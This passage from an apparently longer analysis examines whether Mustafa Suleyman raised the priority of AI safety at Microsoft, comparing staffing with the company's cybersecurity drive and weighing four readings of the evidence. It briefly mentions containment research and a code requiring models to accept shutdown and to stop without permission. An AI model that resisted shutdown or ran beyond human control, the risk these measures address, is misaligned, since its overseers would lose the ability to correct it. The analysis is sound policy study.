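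In spring 2026, about 30 per cent of the 8,600 US employees who received a retirement-age offer took it. If the new offer had the same uptake, nearly 20,000 people would leave and the workforce would fall from 223,000 to about 203,000. A safety team that neither lost nor hired anyone would then be about 10 per cent larger as a share of the workforce. The actual uptake may be quite different, since the spring offer went to people near retirement. Microsoft has not published which teams are eligible, so responsible AI staff could leave too.

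### Comparing Microsoft with other developers

Economists often deal with shared causes by adding a comparison group. If *M₀* and *M₁* are Microsoft's safety allocation before and after the hire, and *C₀* and *C₁* are those of a similar company that made no such hire, then

*E ≈ (M₁ − M₀) − (C₁ − C₀)*.

If Microsoft's safety staff grew by 40 per cent and a comparison company's by 30, the estimate of Suleyman's effect would be the remaining 10 percentage points. This removes causes that affect both companies, such as the AI Act, the Seoul commitments and alarm about agents, but it works only if the two companies would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Anthropic and OpenAI are poor matches because they trained their own frontier models throughout, so neither had anything like Microsoft's change of contract. Amazon is probably a closer match because it signed the Seoul commitments,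 has invested in Anthropic, and also builds its own models.

The easiest comparison is whether each company has a written policy on severe risks. Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments, and more had joined by February 2025. METR found twelve company policies that year, including Microsoft's. Microsoft moved with the industry on this measure, which leaves little to attribute to Suleyman.

Staff numbers are much harder to compare between companies. Microsoft's total of 400 included part-time contributors who worked mostly on product harms. A rival's count of researchers who study how to control advanced AI would cover a different kind of work, and could reflect a larger effort on frontier safety even if it were smaller. A fair comparison would need full-time equivalents for the same type of work at about the same dates, and each company's total AI staff.

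Goldman and Kahn wrote that Anthropic has a team that studies how to control a future superintelligence, and that Ilya Sutskever had led a similar effort at OpenAI before he left. Microsoft instead gave its superintelligence team the main job of building such systems and treated safety as part of that job, which makes the amount of safety work harder for outsiders to see.

### What a large reallocation looked like in security

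In the same period, Microsoft moved a great deal of effort to another kind of safety, cybersecurity. In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into the email accounts of US officials through Microsoft's systems. Microsoft began its Secure Future Initiative after the break-in, in November 2023. In April 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, criticised the company's security culture. Microsoft expanded the initiative that May to include the board's recommendations and lessons from a separate attack by Russian hackers known as Midnight Blizzard.

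In *Security above all else* (2024), Microsoft ranked security ahead of all other product features and said it would base part of the Senior Leadership Team's pay on meeting security plans and milestones. Suleyman, as a member of that team, was presumably affected.

TechRepublic reported that by September 2024 Microsoft had also made security part of every employee's performance review. Senior leaders had to assess progress every week and update the board every quarter. By comparison, the Responsible AI Council meets quarterly. Some product staff had personal goals for responsible AI, but the security requirement applied to all employees.

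Microsoft's September 2024 progress update, *Securing our future* (2024), said the company had dedicated the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the initiative. The April 2025 update, *Securing our future* (2025), described this as the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months. That is about 31,000 years of work. The November 2025 update, also titled *Securing our future* (2025), raised the number of engineers to 35,000.

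The wording leaves some doubt about what the number means. If 34,000 engineers for 11 months was the total since November 2023, the average over the 17 months to April 2025 was about 22,000. More likely, Microsoft repeated its figure for the first 11 months. Either way, the effort was large. A force of 34,000 would be about 15 per cent of Microsoft's 228,000 employees, while the responsible AI staff of December 2023 were 0.18 per cent.

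These percentages exaggerate the difference because the two figures count different things. The security figure includes the time ordinary engineers spent fixing security faults, converted into full-time posts, but the responsible AI count leaves out most engineers who spend an afternoon correcting a biased feature. Counting that time would narrow the gap, though hardly by a factor of 80.

Microsoft's security drive shows that outsiders can sometimes identify what caused a change inside a company. After an outside review criticised Microsoft, the company responded within about a month and named the review as a reason. It then changed pay, performance reviews and meetings, as well as how staff spent their time. The review did not cause the drive itself, which was already five months old when the review came out.

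Some evidence suggests that the priority lasted. Microsoft left some cybersecurity teams out of the buyouts it offered in October 2026, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Mint's *Microsoft employee of 24 years gets ‘High Priority’ Teams invite mid-AI training*. The Copilot division took part. But Microsoft also left out sales, marketing, data-centre and quantum computing teams, so exclusion suggests that it wants to keep the staff, not that it regards their work as safety.

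Frontier safety would not need 34,000 engineers, but if Suleyman or Nadella had raised its priority in the same way, one would expect some of the same measures, such as a published figure for staff time or executive pay partly tied to results.

### Four readings of what happened

On the most favourable reading, Suleyman raised safety's priority and set limits before events forced him to. In December 2025, seven months before the attack on Hugging Face, he pledged to stop developing any system with "the potential to run away from us", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025). A month earlier he had told Albergotti that capability should no longer be the most important measure of AI. His division then tested its first large reasoning model for harmful answers and published a code requiring models to accept being shut down. By October 2026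 Nadella was also calling for containment.

Microsoft and the other companies that signed in Seoul had already promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Suleyman's pledge therefore adds less than it seems to, although he called his position novel in the industry. It would be new if he kept the promise when doing so hurt Microsoft. TechRadar similarly argued that voluntary commitments face their greatest test when keeping them becomes commercially inconvenient. Microsoft has not announced a model that Suleyman stopped.

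A second possibility is that Suleyman changed Microsoft's language and rules but not its resources. The humanist vocabulary is clearly his, and the code is hard to imagine in the same form without him. Over the same period, Microsoft stopped publishing its responsible AI headcount, and it has not published a safety budget or safety staff count for his division. If so, he influenced what Microsoft promises, while the amount of safety work still depended on Crampton's office, the law and the number of product launches.

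This explanation may treat rules and resources as more separate than they are. Under the code, Microsoft will have to build evaluations, monitor agents and train models to stop when they lack permission. That work takes staff and computing power, although little of it will be visible before the first models trained on the code arrive in 2027. Microsoft could also have increased its safety spending without announcing it.

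The least favourable interpretation is that safety's share of resources fell as model-building grew. Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft’s AI Conscience* cited a GeekWire report that the superintelligence group was hiring more than 100 researchers in the US and London. The team's November 2025 hiring notice did not list safety, so few of those recruits may have been safety specialists. Goldman and Kahn reported significant investment in chips for the team, so its computing power probably grew faster than its staff. Safety testing would need to increase its use of processors at the same rate to keep its share.

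In an open letter that began to circulate before the buyout offer, a group of current and former employees criticised a "speed-at-all-costs" approach to AI and raised concerns about customer safety, Mint reported. The approach they criticised resembles the pressure that John Montgomery described to the ethics and society team in 2022. The letter is evidence of how some staff see the company, but Mint's account of it contains no figures on safety staff.

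A fall in safety staff's share of the workforce would not necessarily mean less protection, because some safety work does not grow with the number of model builders. Part of any fall would come from the contract with OpenAI, since Microsoft could not hire large numbers of frontier model builders while OpenAI was doing that job. Suleyman would be responsible only for the part that another leader would have prevented.

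The last reading is that the public evidence is too thin to choose between the other three. In its favour, both of Microsoft's published headcounts are for 2023, the year before Suleyman arrived. The contract changed within weeks of the new team's launch, and the incidents of 2026 pushed every developer towards the same promises. This reading concerns what outsiders know, so it can be correct even if one of the others is true. It is strongest for staff, money and computing power, and weaker for the code of conduct, where the dates, the wording and his authority all point to him.

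### Evidence that would separate the readings

The first three readings make different predictions about things Microsoft could publish.

| Evidence | He raised safety's priority | He changed only language and rules | The safety share fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time safety staff each year since 2023, with frontier safety counted separately | Frontier safety grows faster after he gained authority | Growth continues at about the earlier pace | Safety staff grow more slowly than AI staff |
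| Safety staff and total staff in the superintelligence team, November 2025 and now | The share rises | The share stays about the same | The share falls |
| Processor hours for safety tests and research | They grow faster than hours for training models | They grow at about the same rate | They grow more slowly |
| Decisions about releases | Microsoft AI delays or restricts a model at a real cost | Staff cite the new rules, but launch dates do not move | Tests become shorter as launches increase |

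Staff figures for the superintelligence team would be the most useful, because Suleyman managed that team and the figures would show whether safety staffing kept up with its growth. Microsoft could publish them without revealing anything about its models.

Figures alone could not rule out the contract and the incidents as causes. To credit Suleyman, one would also need to know who asked for a change and when. A budget request from him for containment research, dated before July 2026 and approved after other executives had resisted it, would be strong evidence of his influence. A request that Crampton's office made before he joined, and that Microsoft finally granted in 2026, would be evidence against it. Emails and messages that show this usually become public only through lawsuits, leaks or former employees, which is how outsiders learned why Microsoft broke up the ethics and society team.
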